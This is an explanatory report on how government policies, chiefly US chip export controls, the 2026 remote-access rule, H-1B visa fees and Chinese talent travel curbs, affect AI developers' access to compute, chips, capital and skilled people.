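# How national policies shape competition between AI developers and their access to resources

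## What AI developers compete for and how governments affect it

AI developers are the companies and research institutes that train artificial intelligence models, the software behind chatbots, coding agents and image generators. Training a large model means adjusting billions of internal values, called parameters, which takes thousands of specialised processors running together for weeks or months. Developers need more processors to answer users' requests once the model is trained. The industry calls this computing power "compute". Developers also need electricity, capital, data, skilled people and, in many cases, access to rival firms' models.

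Governments affect all of these by licensing exports, paying subsidies, deciding whose products public bodies buy, issuing visas and writing rules for the models themselves. A few countries hold most of the supply of several inputs, so one government's decision can change what a company on another continent can build.

| Input | Who controls most of it | Where governments can intervene |
|---|---|---|
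| AI chips | US designers, a Taiwanese manufacturer, South Korean memory makers, a Dutch machine maker | Export licences, tariffs, purchasing rules |
| Electricity | National grids and generators; China generates more than twice as much as the United States | Grid connections, planning permission, power prices |
| Capital | US investors and cloud companies; in China, also the state | Subsidies, state funds, investment screening |
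| Data | Publishers, online platforms and their users, in many countries | Copyright, privacy and data-transfer law |
| Skilled people | The United States and China, with India a large source of migrants | Visas, travel limits, research grants |
| Other firms' models | US firms for the strongest closed models, Chinese firms for many open ones | Limits on who may use a model or copy from it |

Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University figures reported by Fortune (2026). The Chinese figure probably leaves out a good deal of investment, because Beijing also invests through state "guidance funds" that databases of private capital miss (The Next Web, 2026).

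No country dominates data the way Taiwan dominates chipmaking. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cites a projection that developers could exhaust the stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. It found no definitive evidence that machine-written text can fully replace human-written text in the first stage of training. Developers have turned to private collections instead. Amazon, for instance, licensed the New York Times's articles in May 2025. As developers depend more on such deals, copyright law affects their costs more.

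Access to rivals' models matters because engineers use strong models to write code and run research, and because a developer can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. The owner of a closed model can cut off a customer's access. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models for 2025, and developers offered 45 of them through an online interface without releasing the parameters. Other developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run these "open-weight" models.

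### The main developers

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were some way behind. The leading Chinese developers were Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), Alibaba and DeepSeek, with ByteDance and MiniMax also active. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments that placed the best Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed US models in mid-2026.

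Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, puts the United States and China far ahead of all other countries. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. Such counts are a poor guide to quality, though. Alibaba released 11 notable models that year and Anthropic released seven, but Anthropic's were stronger.

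### The chip supply chain

The supply chain for AI chips starts in the Netherlands, where ASML makes the only machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses those machines to make almost every leading AI chip, from designs by American firms such as Nvidia and AMD. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to the processor. TSMC and specialists such as Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor package and test the parts. Server makers build the packaged chips into racks, and a data-centre operator installs the racks and supplies power, cooling and fast network links. The AI developer either owns the data centre or rents time on it.

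Stanford HAI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google and Amazon, which design chips partly for their own use, supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share.

A government can intervene at any of these links, but some interventions take effect sooner than others. If the Dutch government refuses an export licence for a lithography machine, it prevents a factory from making chips years later, whereas a US refusal to license a finished processor affects the buyer immediately. A rule against remote access, which means using chips in a data centre over a network without owning or importing them, can cut a developer off from hardware already running abroad. The US government has more influence over this supply chain than any other, because the Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers all rely on some American technology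 and the US claims legal authority over many goods made with it.

A developer cut off from new chips falls further behind over time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for AI work, doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a developer limited to one generation has chips half as fast as the newest after about 17 months, and a quarter as fast after less than three years. Memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Memory has therefore improved more slowly than the processors that depend on it, which helps explain why the Korean memory suppliers matter so much.

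### Three limits on usable compute

A developer can use only as much compute as the tightest of three limits allows: what it can pay for, what governments permit it to use, and what suppliers can build and power. Relaxing either of the other two limits does not give it more compute.

Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 had the combined computing capacity of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, and that the data centres around them could draw 29.6 gigawatts. That is roughly 580,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that ratio, a developer with a 100-megawatt grid connection could run about 58,000 H100-equivalents, even if it had a licence for 100,000 and the cash for 200,000. A bigger connection or chips that do more work per watt would raise that number, but a subsidy or a more generous licence would not.

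Alibaba runs one of the largest cloud businesses in the world and could afford large numbers of Nvidia's newest processors, but Nvidia is not allowed to ship them to China without a US export licence. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that chips subject to such controls outperformed uncontrolled ones by a factor of 23.6, a gap that more recent changes in US policy could shrink to 3.54.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer in Seattle, needs no export licence to use Nvidia chips at home, but it cannot spend as much as the big companies. Its OLMo 3.1 Think model has about 32 billion parameters, while xAI's Grok 4 has an estimated 3 trillion. Careful selection of training data made up for part of the difference, and Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several benchmarks. That seems generous, since its own chart for one mathematics exam shows 78.1% for OLMo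 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4. Universities are in a similar position to the institute, and academia produced only one notable model in 2025, compared with 87 from industry.

Public money for computing time would help the Allen Institute a good deal but do little to get Alibaba the chips it cannot import. An export licence would help Alibaba get those chips, but it would do little for the Allen Institute.

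### Compute in a country and compute for its developers

National totals of computing power can mislead, because the chips inside a country's borders are not always available to its developers. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of computing power by region, gives China about 11%. Epoch counts machines by location, while the forecast counts them by owner and measures their power draw, so the lower figure does not mean that China's share fell. Nvidia chips that a Chinese developer rents from a Malaysian operator in Malaysia would not count toward China's share in either estimate.

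The number of data centres in a country is an even less reliable measure of its computing capacity. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, but warns that these counts ignore size and computing capacity. Germany has more data centres than China by this count, yet according to Epoch AI it has only a marginal role in AI clusters.

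Access also depends on the kind of facility. Prabhakar and colleagues distinguish public supercomputers, private company clusters and commercial cloud regions. Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public machine with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, can serve outside researchers if its access rules allow it. A private cluster may bring a country jobs and electricity demand without giving local developers any computing time. A cloud region sells to local customers, but its presence alone is little guide to its prices or how many AI chips it holds.

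Ownership of compute is concentrated even in the United States, which has the most. According to Epoch AI, five American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google and Meta train leading models themselves, but OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on capacity that other companies own. Epoch AI also concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to the top developers, so they can grow by taking a larger share of existing compute. If their share keeps rising, they will eventually be able to grow only as fast as the industry builds new capacity.

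### Four instruments of policy

Governments have four main ways of changing these conditions.

- Denial keeps an input from a foreign developer or country, usually through export licences or limits on remote access. It lowers what the target may use.
- Support lowers a developer's costs through grants, tax relief, cheap electricity or time on a public cluster. It raises what the developer can pay for and, where the money goes into power plants or factories, what suppliers can build.
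- Preference for domestic suppliers steers purchases towards home-made chips, cloud services or models. It gives those suppliers revenue.
- Regulation sets conditions for building, training or selling. It can add cost and delay, and it can also close off data or a market.

The same measure can help one firm and hurt another in the same country. When a government tells its AI developers to buy local processors, the local chipmaker gains customers, but the developers can no longer choose foreign chips. If the local chips are slower, the order affects the developers much as a foreign export ban would.

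Prabhakar and colleagues argue that a policy's legal form also matters, because a statute can create a duty but leave the details to later rules, while voluntary guidance may describe a practice more fully but carry no penalty. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, for example, relies on guidance and public disclosure rather than penalties for companies, while the European Union's AI Act imposes binding obligations, a difference that a count of national AI laws would not show.

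### Skilled people, visas and travel limits

Governments can block or support the movement of people, much as they do with chips. In data that exclude China, Stanford HAI counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. US technology firms recruit many foreign specialists on the H-1B, a temporary work visa for skilled jobs with an annual cap of 85,000 that applies to most employers. The usual fees are about $2,000 to $5,000, according to *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (Pavithran, 2026).

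On 19 September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation adding a $100,000 fee to petitions for H-1B work visas. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, describes the policy changes and court rulings that followed. In October the immigration service limited the fee to new petitions for people outside the country, so foreign students already at US universities could still move to an H-1B without paying it. A federal court in Washington upheld the fee in December, but another in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. In September 2026 Trump extended the proclamation for a year, and on 30 September a third court blocked it on procedural grounds. As of late November the government had suspended the fee while the cases continued.

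The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a rule proposed in August, would introduce a permanent version of the fee. It would charge $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap, including those for holders of US advanced degrees, and so would cover the foreign graduates whom the proclamation spared. The law lets the department recover the cost of handling applications, and the department argues that this includes work across the whole immigration system, even at other departments. AIP calls that reading novel and expects lawsuits. *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the department's own estimate that the fee would paralyse 76% of small businesses, presumably meaning those that sponsor such workers.

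The government has also changed the lottery that allocates the capped visas. Each application now gets one to four entries, depending on the job's wage level, as Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) explains. In the first round under the new system, 71.5% of the people selected held a US advanced degree, up from 57% a year earlier, according to Outlook Business. The change should benefit AI developers, who pay well and hire many people with doctorates.

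Early figures suggest that the fee hurt large and small employers of ordinary engineers more than it hurt the AI companies. *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn't flinch at Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026) reports that applications for the 2027 allocation fell 38%, from 343,981 to 211,600. The new lottery began in the same round, so the drop cannot be attributed to the fee alone. The number of petitions for workers abroad is a more direct measure, because the fee applied to those petitions. It fell 87%, according to a court filing cited in a report that The American Bazaar relays. This evidence is second-hand, but the decline is hard to explain without the fee.

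Business Today (2026) reports that certified applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic, from 20 to 63 at OpenAI and from 641 to 765 at Nvidia between early 2025 and early 2026. They fell by 20% at Microsoft, 30% at Amazon and 64% at Google. If Anthropic had owed the fee on all 59 applications, it would have paid $5.9 million, a small sum for a company of its size. It probably owed much less, because certified applications can cover people already in the country. Munis notes that Nvidia's total includes transfers and promotions. Google was also laying off staff at the time, which could also have reduced its applications.

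Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. These figures are based on net flow (arrivals minus departures), so the fall could reflect more departures as well as fewer arrivals. Net flow was still positive in 2025. The visa fee existed for only the last few months of that year, so it can explain little of the fall.

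China has tried to attract foreign specialists while making it harder for its own to leave. Its K visa, for young science and technology professionals with at least a bachelor's degree, formally took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *K visa launched to attract STEM talent* (2025). Applicants don't need a Chinese employer (Times Higher Education, *China unveils new visa to lure young science and tech specialists*), which makes the visa looser on paper than the H-1B. But the category had still not appeared on the official application service in late December, according to Wilde's *So… What’s Happening With China’s K-Visa?* (2025). Consultants who spoke to Domino Theory thought the slow start was deliberate and said that Beijing wanted a small number of leading experts.

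The controls on departure appear to have moved faster. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported, from unnamed sources, that important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers have asked some of them to hand over their passports. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July, that add restrictions on sending technical staff across borders. These measures may keep know-how in China, but a researcher thinking of joining DeepSeek now has to consider whether the company will hold their passport.

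## How US licences decide who can use advanced chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence and who can get one. It considers how powerful a chip is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Its rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover almost everything TSMC makes for Nvidia, because TSMC relies on American technology.

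When a shipment needs a licence, the outcome depends largely on BIS's published review policy. The agency refuses almost every application under a presumption of denial, while applicants that meet the stated conditions have a real chance of approval under case-by-case review. BIS can open or close a market by changing the review policy alone, as it did for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026.

### How BIS measures a chip's power

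BIS ranks AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations:

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying the speed by the bit length roughly cancels that effect. If number formats give different results, the highest result counts. The speed must be for dense calculations. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, and using those speeds would double the result.

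According to Nvidia's specifications, the version of the H100 for large servers performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by 8, the number of bits, gives a TPP of 15,832. At 16 bits, the chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 16 gives almost the same TPP. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000, so one B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

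| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Chips that add up to 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | about 760 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | about 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | about 330 |

The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 because Nvidia improved the memory and left the processor's speed unchanged. Memory bandwidth strongly affects how quickly a model can answer users, so TPP understates how much better the H200 is for that work.

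### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The first broad controls date from 7 October 2022. A law-firm summary on JD Supra describes them as aimed at the sourcing, production and development of Chinese semiconductors and the equipment for making them. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a limit equivalent to a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, but applied it only to chips that could also exchange data with one another at high speed. Nvidia kept selling to China by offering versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a measure of performance relative to chip size. BIS said the 2023 rules reinforced the original limits on China's ability to buy and make advanced chips.

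Nvidia then designed a much slower chip for China, the H20. The US government required a licence for that chip too in April 2025, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every country and created a new control on the parameters of the most advanced closed models. Close allies would have had easy access, while most other countries would have faced caps on the chips they could import.

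In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal it for another 18 months. Exporters had to work out which parts of the published regulations still mattered. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, added to the confusion in May 2026 when it found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a "rule" that BIS should have submitted to Congress. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt say they think the decision had little practical effect, since the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

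### Case-by-case review for the H200

In early December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). BIS issued the corresponding rule on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

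The B200 exceeds both limits, but the H200 is well within them. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, is under the TPP limit by less than 1%, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit the H200 and MI325X.

Meeting the technical limits only gets an application considered. The exporter must also certify or show that:

- US customers will not wait longer for chips because of the sale, and the order will not take factory capacity away from chips for them.
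- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of shipments to US customers.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and keep prohibited users, such as military bodies, from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from each shipment before it leaves.

The applicant must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a buyer running a cloud service needs BIS's agreement to pass models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the application.

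The 50% cap applies to each product separately. If Nvidia had shipped 300,000 H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 150,000 to China. As Americans switch to newer chips, they buy fewer H200s, so the number Nvidia can ship to China grows more slowly.

The government collects its 25% as an import duty, presumably because the US Constitution bans taxes on exports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, while re-exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, and a presidential proclamation puts a 25% tariff on advanced chips that pass through on their way to foreign customers. Baker McKenzie concludes that the rule and the tariff together carry out Trump's announcement.

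### When H200 sales began and stopped

Deliveries took months to start. On 24 February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The next day Nvidia disclosed its first licence, which Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) said covered a small number of chips. The US government later cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that none had shipped yet because Beijing had told its technology companies to pause their orders.

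Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed the first shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China on 14 July. He told a House committee that the quantity was "trivial", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). In late August, H200 sales in China still made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to the headline of Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1%* (2026).

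By then ByteDance and Tencent had begun to receive chips. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. That condition is puzzling because the January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

Nvidia's sales to China of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, then rose sharply, reaching $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

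At an assumed price of about $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought about 80,000 of the chips. That is less than 0.5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Stanford HAI's estimate, but even a quarter of them would make a large training cluster for a single Chinese developer. The duty on all 80,000 would have been about $600 million if customs officials valued them at their sale price.

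### Chinese-owned companies outside China

The 2022 controls applied to shipments to China. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China. For example, an exporter needs a licence to send these chips to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, even for use in Singapore. The rule also covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau and the other places in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo, but China is the only one with leading AI developers.

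The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into a section of the regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later declined to enforce, and some exporters asked whether it still applied. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, BIS said that it did. The agency let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using chips they already had but, as Rosenbaum and Levitt point out, did not define the term.

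The guidance covered chips that a Chinese company received, but not chips that a Malaysian operator bought and rented to a Chinese company over the internet. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that until November 2026 US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from renting computing power to customers in countries where they could not have sent the chips.

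### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the National Security Council and the Treasury wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) In Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

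The rule regulates the chips that go into the data centre rather than redefining renting as an export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or the other listed places. The bureau reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that the January rule kept for chips going to Chinese companies' own sites abroad. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting chips than of owning them.

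According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a volume of chips is significant under the control if its combined total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. Based on each chip's TPP, that is about 758 H100s or 333 B200s.

The threshold, equivalent to about 758 H100s, is small by the standards of the leading developers. That many chips would fill about 95 eight-chip servers and, at the world's average ratio of computing capacity to data-centre power, draw about 1.3 megawatts. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800s to train its V3 model, released in late 2024. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so that cluster would have come to about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the threshold. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing capacity to run a modest service or adjust an existing model, but not enough to train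 a leading one in a reasonable time.

The threshold counts only TPP and ignores memory, a weakness that the January rule partly avoided. An operator with 700 H200s therefore has the same score as one with 700 H100s, even though H200s can serve users faster. Because the threshold is fixed, Chinese customers will also reach it with fewer chips as each generation gets faster.

The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. If an operator gave Chinese customers access to 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total would be 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, and the operator would need a licence. Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

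The control also applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre that served only Malaysian customers later starts serving Chinese ones in significant volume, its owner or operator must obtain a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. The control also covers chips inside a foreign manufacturer's server. Many other US export rules exempt a foreign product if its American content is small enough, but BIS allows no such exemption here.

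Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to an operator that depends on regular deliveries of Nvidia chips.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption should matter a good deal to a company like ByteDance, which runs very large recommender systems and also trains AI models.

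BIS also makes assertions about whether earlier arrangements for remote access by Chinese companies were legal, and these could cause disputes. Morrison Foerster calls them "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may now find that the government disagrees with its lawyers.

BIS also made it harder for chip factories and packaging firms to show that an advanced chip from a designer in a restricted country is not a data-centre chip, which should limit Chinese designers' use of foreign factories. It repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model parameters. A buyer without Chinese ownership or Chinese customers can now generally import advanced chips without a licence, unless the buyer is in a country subject to a separate licence requirement.

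### Five more countries and an exemption for American companies

The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips might end up with a buyer or country that the rules exclude. The government can add more countries, and it has threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements for any country that tolerates evasion.

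Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, and their suppliers only have to file reports, which Stan says are monthly. The Bureau of Industry and Security states this exemption only for the five-country licence, so it does not appear to cover a US company that rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers. The rules for data centres in Malaysia are now roughly as follows.

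| Owner and customers of the data centre | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese owner, own use | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Malaysian owner, Chinese customers above the threshold | No licence in practice | Licence needed for the chips and the service |
| Malaysian owner, Malaysian customers | No licence in practice | Licence needed for the chips |
| US owner, Malaysian customers | No licence in practice | No licence, but reports |
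| US owner, Chinese customers above the threshold | No licence in practice | Licence needed |

In 2022, whether a chip needed a licence depended mainly on the country where it would be installed. The four data centres in the table with non-Chinese owners would face different licence requirements even if they stood on the same street in Johor and contained identical chips. BIS now needs to know who owns the operator and who owns its customers. Much of this work falls to exporters and data centres, which must trace indirect ownership when they check customers.

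The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals. Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian operator each order 5,000 B200s to serve Malaysian banks. Microsoft's supplier can ship at once and file a report, while the Malaysian operator's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait, with no guarantee of approval. At the doubling time of 1.43 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the best available chips would become about 27% faster during a six-month wait. A bank that needs capacity now would have good reason to choose Microsoft.

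One argument for the distinction is security, since US authorities can investigate and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. But the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Malaysian operator with a perfect compliance record does not qualify. The five big American hyperscalers already own most of the world's AI compute, and the rule makes it easier for them to expand in these countries. The size of the effect will depend on how fast BIS grants licences to everyone else, and in early December the rule had been in force for only about two weeks.

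### The Megaspeed case

The rule came out during a scandal about enforcement. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of passing some of the Nvidia chips it bought to China.

In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to the official timeline cited in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). Nvidia blocked further sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia stresses that it did so voluntarily, since Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements, and BIS had not sent an "is informed" letter, its formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer.

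Two committees of the House of Representatives questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for 11 hours on 1 December 2026. In his prepared statement, he said he believed Nvidia had complied with all export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, contrary to his earlier denials. The committee's Republicans reported that Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling.

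Huang made a similar concession in public two days later, before the Senate Banking Committee. The Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia's chips have been improperly diverted* (2026) says he conceded that smuggling was likely, and describes him as Nvidia's "reinstated" chief executive.

Huang has therefore accepted that some chips probably reached China improperly, but his critics allege much more. Neither Meeks's statement nor the AP's summary includes an admission from him that Megaspeed diverted chips, that Nvidia knew of it or that he gave Alice Huang confidential information, and in his prepared statement he denied believing any of these things. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, used her opening statement to accuse him of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors, and perhaps to regulators, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen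 Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). No court has ruled on these accusations.

The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complained that chips were being diverted to Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Diversion breaks the licence rules, but until 19 November most lawyers would have thought that renting chips remotely was legal.

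Members of both parties have also criticised the administration. Meeks wants to know why it did not tell Nvidia about its concerns, and why it did not vet and reject applications to export H200s. After the House interview, Scott ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro, and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for failing to blacklist Megaspeed sooner. Gioino notes that if BIS suspected Megaspeed but never sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, Huang's defence becomes easier and Lutnick's position harder.

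### Bills in Congress

All of these controls are regulations, so a president can loosen them without Congress's approval, as Trump did for the H200. Several bills would limit that power.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the export-control statute so that BIS could regulate remote use directly rather than through the chips. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had evidently not become law by mid-November, since Wiley treats the 2009 opinion as the governing position until the new rule. The bill would still matter now that the rule exists, because it would strengthen BIS's position if an operator challenged its authority over cloud services in court.

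The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, days after BIS changed its policy on the H200. A third proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Congress left it out of the annual defence act in December 2025, but BIS's January rule similarly required exporters to certify that US customers would not face delays.

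Any bill that has not become law by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

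## How Chinese developers have adapted to the chip limits

Chinese developers train and run their models on far less computing power than their American rivals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand for AI services to estimate the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as a separate estimate based on chip supply. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, puts the American lead in compute at about six to one.

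Smugglers brought in some of China's chips, but developers have also adapted lawfully. They rent chips abroad, move work to Chinese chips, design models that need less compute, and publish models for others to run.

### Renting compute abroad

Tencent, which owns the WeChat messaging service, made a $1.2 billion deal to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, or 45 times the volume at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence. Alibaba and ByteDance rented chips in Southeast Asia. These deals were legal at the time and gave the companies access to a generation of chips that Nvidia could not ship to them in China. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the US government may have left cloud access open on purpose, because this let it see what Chinese companies were doing and gave it something to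 threaten them with later.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese developers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that rentals from US providers could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60%. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The two figures are compatible, since a 60% increase would make rented compute 37.5% of the new total.

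Renting is risky because another government can end it. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data-centre plans abroad. A lack of money was not holding Alibaba back, as its capital expenditure had risen 60% in a year, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the September quarter.

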